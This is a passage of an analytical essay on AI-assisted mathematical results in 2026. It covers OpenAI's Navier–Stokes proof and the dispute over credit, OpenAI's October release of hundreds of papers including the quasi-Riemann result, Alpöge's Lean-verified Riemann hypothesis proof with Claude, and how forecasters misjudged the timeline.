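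Like tree-of-thought search, this search kept several approaches open and moved effort to the ones that looked best. But in tree-of-thought search no information passes between branches, while here the agents exchanged messages and Codex combined ideas from separate groups. Each branch was also a whole line of research rather than a single step. And people, not a scoring model, made the most consequential choice, to drop the other Millennium problems after the Euler result.

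OpenAI's account doesn't explain how agents in a group divided the work, how they checked each other's arguments before the Lean stage, or how often they accepted a proof that turned out to be wrong. It also doesn't describe how the model was trained, so there is no evidence either way about process supervision. Because OpenAI describes only one run, nobody outside the company can estimate how often such a run would succeed.

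### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

Lean verified the theorem but not the written proof, which is more than 160 pages long. Bastounis and colleagues compared the written proof with the Lean code and found differences, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. In one estimate, the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. A bound on the pressure also differs in both statement and proof.

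This matters mostly to people who want to learn from the proof. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) argued in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that solving such problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that without understanding, even the Navier–Stokes problem matters far less than popular accounts suggest. Two weeks after the announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were getting little from the proof.

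### Buckmaster and Alpöge

Tao was writing about another team. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on related problems in a personal collaboration. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

They started from a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, that builds a singularity in layers. The method begins with a smooth flow and adds a small ripple with a short wavelength. Tao explains that the flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates and can amplify a still finer one. After infinitely many layers, the flow blows up.

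Each layer also adds a little to the outside force, and the sum has to stay smooth. A ripple of height a and frequency k has an mth derivative of about a·kᵐ. If the nth layer adds a force with k = 2ⁿ and a = 2^(−5n), the total force has four finite derivatives, but the contributions to the fifth don't shrink and those to the sixth grow without limit. If the heights fell much faster, like 2^(−n²), every derivative would stay finite. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations could blow up, but only with a rough force.

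On August 15 Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a blow-up of the Euler equations with a smooth force, and a week later they had verified it in Lean. The language models' written proof was nearly unreadable, so the pair began rewriting it. They published the result, along with results for two simpler equations, just before midnight on September 7. This was earlier than planned, because news of their work had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologized that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop". That evening Tao judged the method very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later.

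Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* pointed out that OpenAI had solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but not as many experts imagine it. Most of them leave out the outside force because they assumed it makes no difference. Buckmaster and Alpöge solved that version on November 20 by proving that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force, which is a stronger result because zero counts as a smooth force.

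For the unforced Navier–Stokes equations, the team used a more conventional approach than layers. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes two stages. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Researchers had expected an approach like this to work. The team again relied heavily on AI and formalized the proof in Lean. Tao finds the general strategy clear but thinks the paper still needs to be written up properly. A day later, Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported that the central numerical calculation was not yet public. Tao finds a companion proof for the unforced Euler equations, with Matei Coiculescu, easier to read. OpenAI's agents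 had already proved that theorem in September.

### The dispute over credit

The two sides agree that OpenAI's effort began after a rumor about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. They disagree about how much of that work reached OpenAI and what happened next.

According to Buckmaster's statement, as Scientific American reports it, OpenAI turned to forcing after it became aware of the pair's work. He says that on September 6 Bubeck and a colleague offered him sole authorship of a paper on the Navier–Stokes result, which would acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He also says Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge because Alpöge works for a competitor. Buckmaster alleges that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, and says he got no answer. He added that he did not know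 whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI has denied the allegations and, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*, specifically rejects Buckmaster's account of how the work began. OpenAI says it contacted the pair after finishing because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It offered a joint announcement recognizing their priority, and offered to show them all of its prompts and later the proof. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It recognizes their priority on the forced Euler problem and doesn't intend to claim the Clay prize.

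Using forcing is not in itself evidence of a leak. Versions C and D of the official problem allow it, so a systematic search would include them. OpenAI says it assigned these versions to separate groups of agents, but does not say when or why the effort concentrated on them. Its proof uses one contracting vortex with pulses around it, which looks quite different from a cascade of layers, although both rely on a background flow that amplifies small oscillations.

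Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a strong claim to credit whichever account is right. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called them the heroes of the story, and Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on their work. Yet OpenAI's paper doesn't mention them in its section on previous work.

### What a rumor is worth

A false rumor that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem prompted OpenAI's effort. The rumor was still useful because it made an expensive search look worthwhile. If a search costs $6.5 million and a company thinks it has a 1 in 50 chance of success, the expected cost per solution is $325 million. A rumor that adds no mathematical knowledge but raises the estimated chance to 1 in 4 lowers the expected cost to $26 million.

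If OpenAI's account is complete, its staff learned from the rumor that problems of this kind were within reach, but not how to solve one. The proof would then be no less of an achievement for the model. But it wouldn't show that a company could pick a famous problem at random, spend the same amount and expect a solution. The Euler result gave better guidance than the rumor because the agents could build on its proof, which dealt with a closely related problem.

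Experts had also narrowed the question. Tao wrote that most of them by then expected a blow-up with a smooth force to be possible, and the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were public. AlphaEvolve did much better on one problem once its users told it that a better construction existed. Agents with a copy of the internet could find similar hints on their own, though OpenAI hasn't said whether they did or whether the prompts mentioned the rumor.

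Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumor of an unpatched bug can be enough for someone to start agents searching for it. Mathematicians have usually been free to mention a breakthrough before writing it up, but doing so is riskier if a competitor can respond with thousands of agents the same day.

### Whether users' drafts helped the model

OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. Such data could still contain the pair's mathematics. The timing is also consistent with this possibility, because the pair had their breakthrough on August 15 and OpenAI began training the new model on August 28.

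In its defense, OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result concerns unforced flow. These differences are good evidence against copying but weaker evidence against a subtler influence, since a model could learn from a draft that smooth forcing works, or pick up a useful technique, and still write a very different proof. Outsiders can't test for such influence without access to the training data.

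Such data could not fully explain the result, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes themselves. According to Quanta Magazine, the closest they had come was an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of the equations. Even if the model had learned everything in their drafts, it or the agents using it still had to handle full viscosity. The main uncertainty is how far the model started from the solution.

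### The problems that stayed open

Besides Navier–Stokes, five Millennium problems were open when the run began: the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI tried its system on all five and announced no solution to any. Of the 300 billion tokens, about 170 billion, worth $8.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The Euler proof probably used few of these, because 100 agents working for 50 hours do only as much as 10,000 agents do in half an hour.

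These failures are hard to interpret, because OpenAI moved agents away from the other Millennium problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. It hasn't published how long the agents spent on each problem or whether they made any progress. A failed search of a few days is also weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with an Anthropic model less than three months later.

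## OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results in October 2026

On October 6, 2026, four weeks after announcing its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. An unreleased internal model produced the results, which cover most areas of mathematics and much of theoretical computer science. OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. In August it had announced solutions to ten problems for less than $2,000 each, and Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. The October release is the best evidence yet on how often such a model succeeds and in how many fields.

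### Papers, problems and errors

Press reports give different totals mostly because some count papers (722) and others count problems or small groups of related problems (372). There are about two papers for each problem or group. In theoretical computer science, for example, Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 73 papers in 40 groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (October 19, 2026) gives a total of 377 results. The extra five may be later additions or come from a different way of counting.

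OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release, leaving 719 of the original 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs by October 10, and calls this normal for research mathematics. These counts include only errors found in four days, so they provide little evidence of how many remain.

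About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Someone has to check the remaining 216 or so by reading the argument, and OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The arguments are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favorite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". This doesn't show that the result is wrong, because a weaker model may reject a correct proof that it can't follow.

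Even the Lean proofs needed some human checking. Leech and colleagues write that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### What the success rate measures

The headline success rate is 372 out of about 4,000, or 9%. But OpenAI counted results that either resolve a problem or make substantial progress on it, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports. Leech and colleagues put full solutions at 63% of the 372, and solutions to special cases at another 27%. The rate therefore depends on what we count:

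| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The last row may include partial results, since Lean can verify a special case as easily as a whole conjecture. Whether a result is full or partial also depends on how the problem is worded. The release's most famous theorem, about the zeros of the zeta function, fully settles the quasi-Riemann hypothesis but is only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.

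A success rate depends as much on the problems as on the model, so the drop from the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier doesn't mean that the model got worse. A company could raise its rate by picking problems that look tractable and lower it by adding famous ones. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't explain how the company chose the 4,000 problems, so we can't treat them as a random sample of open problems or apply the 9% to any particular one. For the same reason, the figure isn't directly comparable with Aletheia's 0.6% on the Erdős problems, though a difference that large probably reflects some real progress.

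The results include 90 problems from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal. With a 9% success rate, a company that makes 4,000 attempts gets hundreds of theorems, while a mathematician who cares about one problem will most likely get nothing.

### One prompt, one agent, three hours

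Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI produced most of the results by giving one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this is 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many.

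These figures cover only the successes. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost $100 to $1,000, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per published result. The failed attempts may have cost more than the successful ones, since an agent that finds a proof can stop early.

Most of these results evidently didn't need thousands of agents. They also seem not to have needed an external tree search, although OpenAI's announcement gives too little detail to rule one out. Even a single agent may do a lot of searching, because it can start several lines of reasoning at once, and "three hours of ChatGPT Pro" only measures the amount of computation. I think the model most likely tried and rejected most approaches within its own reasoning, as it did for the unit distance problem. The announcement doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the model to do this, so it isn't evidence for or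 against process supervision.

The zeta function result is an important exception. OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation. The release is therefore good evidence that a long chain of reasoning is enough to solve many open problems, but weaker evidence for the hardest ones.

OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, along with a summary of the model's attempts at each of those problems. Leech and colleagues object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces" because they condense much longer texts. The summaries can show which approaches the model tried, but not how often it repeated itself, how many ideas it dropped too early, or whether it searched systematically. They also cover less than 3% of the results, and all ten are successes. Researchers would need records of the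 model's attempts at the other 3,600 problems to learn why it failed on them.

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the experiment either. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but rejected this request, arguing that it needs the tests to develop better tools for science.

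### A strip without zeros

For s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex values of s. Its zeros determine how closely the number of primes below x follows a smooth estimate. A zero with real part β causes an error of roughly x^β. The zeros that matter all have real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2.

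The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the much weaker claim that, for some fixed number B below 1, no zero has a real part above B. Before October, nobody had proved this for any B. Mathematicians could exclude zeros from a region next to the line with real part 1, but the region kept narrowing farther up the line.

OpenAI's 199-page paper proves the hypothesis with B = 7/8. The zeros are symmetric around 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. There are roughly 5.5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. If we ignore some slowly growing factors, the new theorem limits the error in the smooth estimate of this count to about 10⁷⁰, so about the first seven digits are right. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁴⁰, so about the first 37 digits would be right.

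Baiying Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, summarizes the proof, which works by contradiction. It describes a certain average in two ways. The average comes from an object called the cubic theta function, and its size depends on a parameter Z. A direct estimate shows that it can't grow faster than about Z^(3/16). The second description contains the reciprocal of an L-function, a relative of the zeta function. Where the L-function is zero, its reciprocal is infinite, and a zero with real part β produces a term that grows like

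Z^(β − 11/16).

If β were 0.9, this term would grow like Z^0.2125, but the direct estimate allows only Z^0.1875. The two exponents are equal when β = 7/8, which gives the boundary. Most of the work is showing that the other terms in the second description are too small to cancel the excess.

The first stage of the proof gives a boundary of 11/12. The second brings selected prime factors of total size Z^ℓ into the average, which moves the boundary to 11/12 − ℓ/4. Setting ℓ = 1/6 gives 7/8. The argument covers a family of L-functions at once. It applies to the zeta function even if that function is not in the family, because one member is the zeta function multiplied by another function and so has all of the zeta function's zeros in this region.

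*Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) uses the theorem to show that there is a prime between x and x + x^(7/8) for every x above 1. If x = n⁸, this interval ends at n⁸ + n⁷, which is less than (n + 1)⁸, so there is always a prime between consecutive eighth powers. Mathematicians already knew that much shorter intervals contain primes when x is very large, but this result also covers smaller x.

The Lean proof is unusually easy to trust because the formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function. At least one outsider has repeated the check. Even so, *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) uses the theorem only as a hypothesis, so its own result would still hold if OpenAI's proof failed. By October 19, Quanta Magazine had reported that experts had worked through the argument, which it contrasted with other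 recent AI proofs.

Others improved the boundary within days. On October 10, Baiying Liu lowered it from 0.875 to about 0.874957 by adjusting the proof's parameters, with help from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and verified the result in Lean. Liu also proved that no choice of parameters can do better with the same estimates. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) added a further estimate and reached 0.8748867. Both gains are tiny compared with the distance to 1/2, so the method seemed to need a new idea to get much further.

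### Hilbert's tenth problem with fractions

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can do this for every equation. Whether an algorithm could do it for solutions in fractions remained open. The two questions differ because some equations, such as 2x = 1, have a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers.

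The obvious approach is to turn questions about whole numbers into questions about fractions. Suppose an equation with x and some extra unknowns could be solved in fractions exactly when x is a whole number. Adding a copy of it for each unknown in any other equation would force those unknowns to be whole numbers. An algorithm for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, and no such algorithm exists. Nobody has found an equation that picks out the whole numbers, though equations can pick out some other sets of fractions. For example, x = a² + b² + c² + d² has a solution in fractions exactly when x is zero or positive.

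OpenAI's model proved in 62 pages that there is no algorithm for fractions either, using an argument that doesn't need such an equation. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, one about elliptic curves and the other a case of a conjecture by Jean-Marc Fontaine and Barry Mazur. As of October 10, nobody had confirmed either result.

This makes the theorem less certain than if it depended only on its own 62 pages. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right would be about 86%. The sign error that invalidated three papers at once shows that this is a practical concern. Mathematicians always build on each other's work, but usually on results that other people have had time to examine.

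### Recombination or new ideas

Mathematicians agree that the zeta function result is important. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that it was AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

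It is much less clear that the proof contains a new idea. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* presents it as partly a success for Dunn's research. The paper does prove a new sieve, a tool for picking out numbers with particular factors, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. One commentator quoted by Leech and colleagues found "nothing much" original in the proof.

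But experts knew these methods and didn't expect them to prove the theorem. In a digest of the October results, the number theorist Frank Calegari called it "a very strong intermediate result" and wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected that even the weaker version would need new concepts. If they were wrong, "recombination" accurately describes the ingredients but understates the achievement. Someone still has to find the right tools and make them work together, and a list of 10,000 tools contains about 167 billion possible sets of three, almost all of them useless.

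The best evidence of original ideas comes from computer science. OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answer from a standard method is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Proofs in this area use codes, which spread information out so that a few spot checks can expose errors. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has spent much of her career on the conjecture. She said the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the two codes that specialists would have expected.

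Moshkovitz also thinks the paper is so badly written that nobody can read it without help from AI. She says it invokes earlier work without explaining how that work can apply despite known impossibility results, and she suspects that a more natural proof may exist. She wrote this on the night of the release, so a slower reading might connect the strange code to something familiar. Aaronson, who is married to her, reported the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Judgments about originality made that early are less reliable than those about the zeta function, where specialists have worked through the argument.

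The release also weakens one earlier reason for doubting that models can do more than search widely. Timothy Gowers had been relieved that the unit distance result was a counterexample and not a proof. Only 78 of the 372 October results are counterexamples, and most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. Some of these may still need only a short set of hints by Gowers's measure, but it would be surprising if all of them did.

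In my view, the 7/8 theorem combines known methods in a way experts had missed, while the code in the Unique Games proof looks like a new construction. Neither is a new theory, and OpenAI asked the model to solve stated problems, so the release couldn't have shown whether the model can build one.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced another result in theoretical computer science. Moon reported on October 27 that OpenAI's models had generated a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

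The hypothesis is about 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition involves up to three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms take about cⁿ steps with a smaller c, and the hypothesis is that c can't be made arbitrarily close to 1. If it is false, then for every c above 1, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in about cⁿ steps.

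With 1,000 variables, 1.3ⁿ is about 10¹¹⁴, while 1.01ⁿ is about 21,000. But these figures leave out constant factors, which may be so large that the faster algorithm is useless in practice. The refutation also doesn't show that P equals NP, which would require an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For instance, a running time of 2^(√n) would contradict the hypothesis but still grow faster than any fixed power of n.

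Most of the immediate effect would be on other theorems. Computer scientists have often assumed the hypothesis to prove that other problems have no fast algorithms. Those proofs remain valid deductions from the hypothesis, but if it is false, they no longer show that the other problems are hard, and faster algorithms for them may exist.

It is less clear how well this refutation has been checked than it is for the Riemann and Unique Games results, which came with Lean proofs. Moon attributes the refutation to OpenAI's own statement, which is weaker evidence than a Lean proof or a specialist's verdict. Running the new algorithms on examples wouldn't settle the matter, because the hypothesis concerns the hardest inputs of every size, and only a checked proof can cover all of them.

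## The Riemann hypothesis: one mathematician working with Claude

OpenAI's October theorem excluded zeros of the zeta function from a quarter of the strip where they could lie. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof that every zero in the strip lies on its middle line, which is the full Riemann hypothesis. He had found it in about six weeks with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that he released a four-page note with the code instead of a paper.

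The hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, so integrating 1/ln t up to x gives a smooth estimate of how many primes there are up to x. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is less than √x · ln x / 8π for every x from 2,657 upward:

| x | Primes up to x | Actual error | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78,498 | 130 | 550 |
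| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 1,701 | 26,075 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | 1,099,403 |

A computer can confirm any row of this table, but only a proof covers every x.

Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. Of the primes below a million, 19,617 end in 1, 19,665 in 3, 19,621 in 7 and 19,593 in 9. The generalized hypothesis limits how much such counts can differ.

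### From August to November

Claude had already worked on the zeta function that summer. Howlett reports in *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that an Anthropic team asked an unreleased version to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It soon gave up and turned to a related question, what share of the zeros can be proved to lie on the critical line. Claude raised the lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate agents vet its approaches. This resembles tree-of-thought search, although each branch was a whole approach, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

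Anthropic described the human contribution as little more than encouragement, such as telling Claude to "keep going". According to the paper, which names Claude (2026) as its author, Jarred Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation", which sounds like more than encouragement. In a companion paper dated a day later, Claude (2026) also credits Alpöge and Ralph Furman with independently rederiving the argument, and Eric Easley with organizing a Lean version.

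James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Howlett that the result contained a real new idea but offered no path to the hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, even though there are infinitely many squares, because the share of squares among the first n numbers shrinks toward zero as n grows.

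The successful route started with an AI-generated result from OpenAI, a competitor of the company where Alpöge works. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's timeline, which runs from OpenAI's announcement of a "Stepanov determinant" on October 6 to the generalized hypothesis on November 16. Alpöge writes that he recognized one of OpenAI's arguments as a version of a method by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, but without a feature called multiplicity.

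### Stepanov's method and the missing multiplicity

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. It concerns the number of solutions to equations such as y² = x³ − 2 when we keep only remainders after division by a prime p. For p = 7 there are seven possible values of x, each with up to two matching values of y. We would expect about seven solutions, and there are six. Under the theorem, the number of solutions for a curve of this kind differs from p by at most 2√p, or about 5.3 here. As with the primes, the error is about the square root of the quantity counted.

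André Weil proved this in the 1940s with advanced geometry. In 1969 Stepanov found an elementary proof for many of the same curves. He constructed a polynomial that is zero at the x-coordinate of every solution. A nonzero polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, so the degree limits the number of solutions.

The limit becomes much sharper if the polynomial has the same zeros many times over. For example, (x − 1)³ is zero at x = 1 with multiplicity 3, which we can confirm by checking that its first two derivatives are also zero there. If a polynomial of degree D has every zero with multiplicity m, it has at most D/m different zeros. In Stepanov's construction, this limit exceeds the expected number by roughly p/m + m, apart from constant factors. For p = 10,007 the excess is:

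| Multiplicity m | Excess, about p/m + m |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,008 |
| 10 | 1,011 |
| 100 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 |

The best choice is m ≈ √p, which gives an error of about √p.

The first half of this argument works for whole numbers. The number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is 184,756. Every prime between 10 and 20 divides it, so their product, 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 = 46,189, can't be larger than 184,756. In the 1850s Pafnuty Chebyshev used numbers like this to put an upper limit on how many primes there can be. A prime that divides the number plays the role of a zero, and the number's size that of the degree. But each of these primes divides the number only once, and for large numbers the resulting limit is about 39% too high.

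To copy Stepanov's method, we would need a number that is divisible by high powers of all these primes but not correspondingly larger. Raising 184,756 to the tenth power doesn't help, because its size grows as fast as its divisibility. Derivatives help to build the extra zeros into polynomials, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge describes this obstacle when he writes that multiplicity is hard to find over the integers.

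He and Claude got around it with theta lifts. A theta function is an infinite sum built from squares, such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, and is unusually symmetric. A theta lift uses one to turn a highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. The proof replaces Chebyshev's single number with a large family of such functions, and it replaces the number's size with a volume calculated from the family. Each lift acts like one unit of multiplicity, so a chain of m lifts acts like m units.

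Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge predicted that this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The length corresponds to Stepanov's choice of m ≈ √p. The trade-off is also similar, because the gain grows in proportion to the number of lifts while the loss from controlling certain denominators grows like the square of that number.

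The last stage compares two estimates of the volume. One shows that the volume can't be too large, and the other is a counterpart of the fact that a nonzero whole number can't be smaller than 1 in size. Both contain the same enormous term, which cancels, so nobody has to calculate it. This leaves an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime powers. An upper limit is enough because a zero off the line would make the sum's error swing too far in both directions.

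### What Alpöge guided and what Claude supplied

According to Alpöge, he was already trying to combine two very different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided the work to the right analogous situation. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he lists the length of the chain among tens of contributions by Claude that amazed him. He also says that he has little mastery of one of the main subjects, automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, and that for some parts he is only paraphrasing Claude's summary. On this account, he mostly set the overall direction, and Claude produced much of the technical argument.

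This account comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that some of its descriptions may need correcting. A four-page note can't show how many approaches failed, how often he rejected a suggestion, or whether Claude would have found the route without him. Parisi and Zamponi published their conversation about jamming, so readers can judge such questions for themselves in that case.

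*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results took one prompt each. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), considers Alpöge perhaps the person most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computation. Giving other number theorists the same model and budget could test this.

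For the same reason, the proof is weak evidence about search methods. A person chose between lines of attack, at least early on, and Claude explored within them. The note doesn't describe an external tree search. It also doesn't cover how Anthropic trained Claude, so it doesn't help show whether process supervision contributed.

### Checking 17 million lines

A written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for anyone to referee by reading, and Alpöge thought it inappropriate to post. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on Xena four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The questions matter because in about 38 of the 290 cases where OpenAI's October theorems came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem.

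The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions a day after the release:

| Question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found it identical |
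| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs of their reliability. The checkers read an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files couldn't affect. There was no paper, so there was no written argument that could differ from the Lean version, as one did for Navier–Stokes.

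Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran separate checks with an AI coding agent. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no placeholder axiom fills a gap in the proof. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

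On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version that proves the same five statements in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein found that it passed six kernels in a five-hour run. Most of the original's length was therefore unnecessary, as Alpöge had predicted.

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo said the draft was far from ready. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and that the argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis. Many of the false statements may be easy to correct,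 but proving that step would be as hard as proving the hypothesis.

### What forecasters expected

Hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026, even after the results of September and October:

| Forecast | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Terence Tao, shortly before the proof | An AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, in July 2026 | The 2040s |
| Metaculus, just before the announcement | 2035 |
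| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records | 10% chance of another Millennium problem falling by the end of 2026 |
| Claude, asked about a 40-day window | 0.05% chance |

Williams reports the forecasts by Tao and the superforecasters, and Mowshowitz reports the others. Tao's guess was 24 years too late, and the last Metaculus forecast was nine years too late. Mowshowitz cautions that many Metaculus users don't update their predictions regularly, so the date they really expected may have been somewhat earlier than 2035.

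The probabilities are harder to judge from one event. If superforecasters give many events a 10% chance, one in ten should happen, so the proof doesn't show that their estimate was unreasonable. Claude gave a chance of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and added that any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. It later acknowledged that it should have treated the question as a hint that a proof might already exist.

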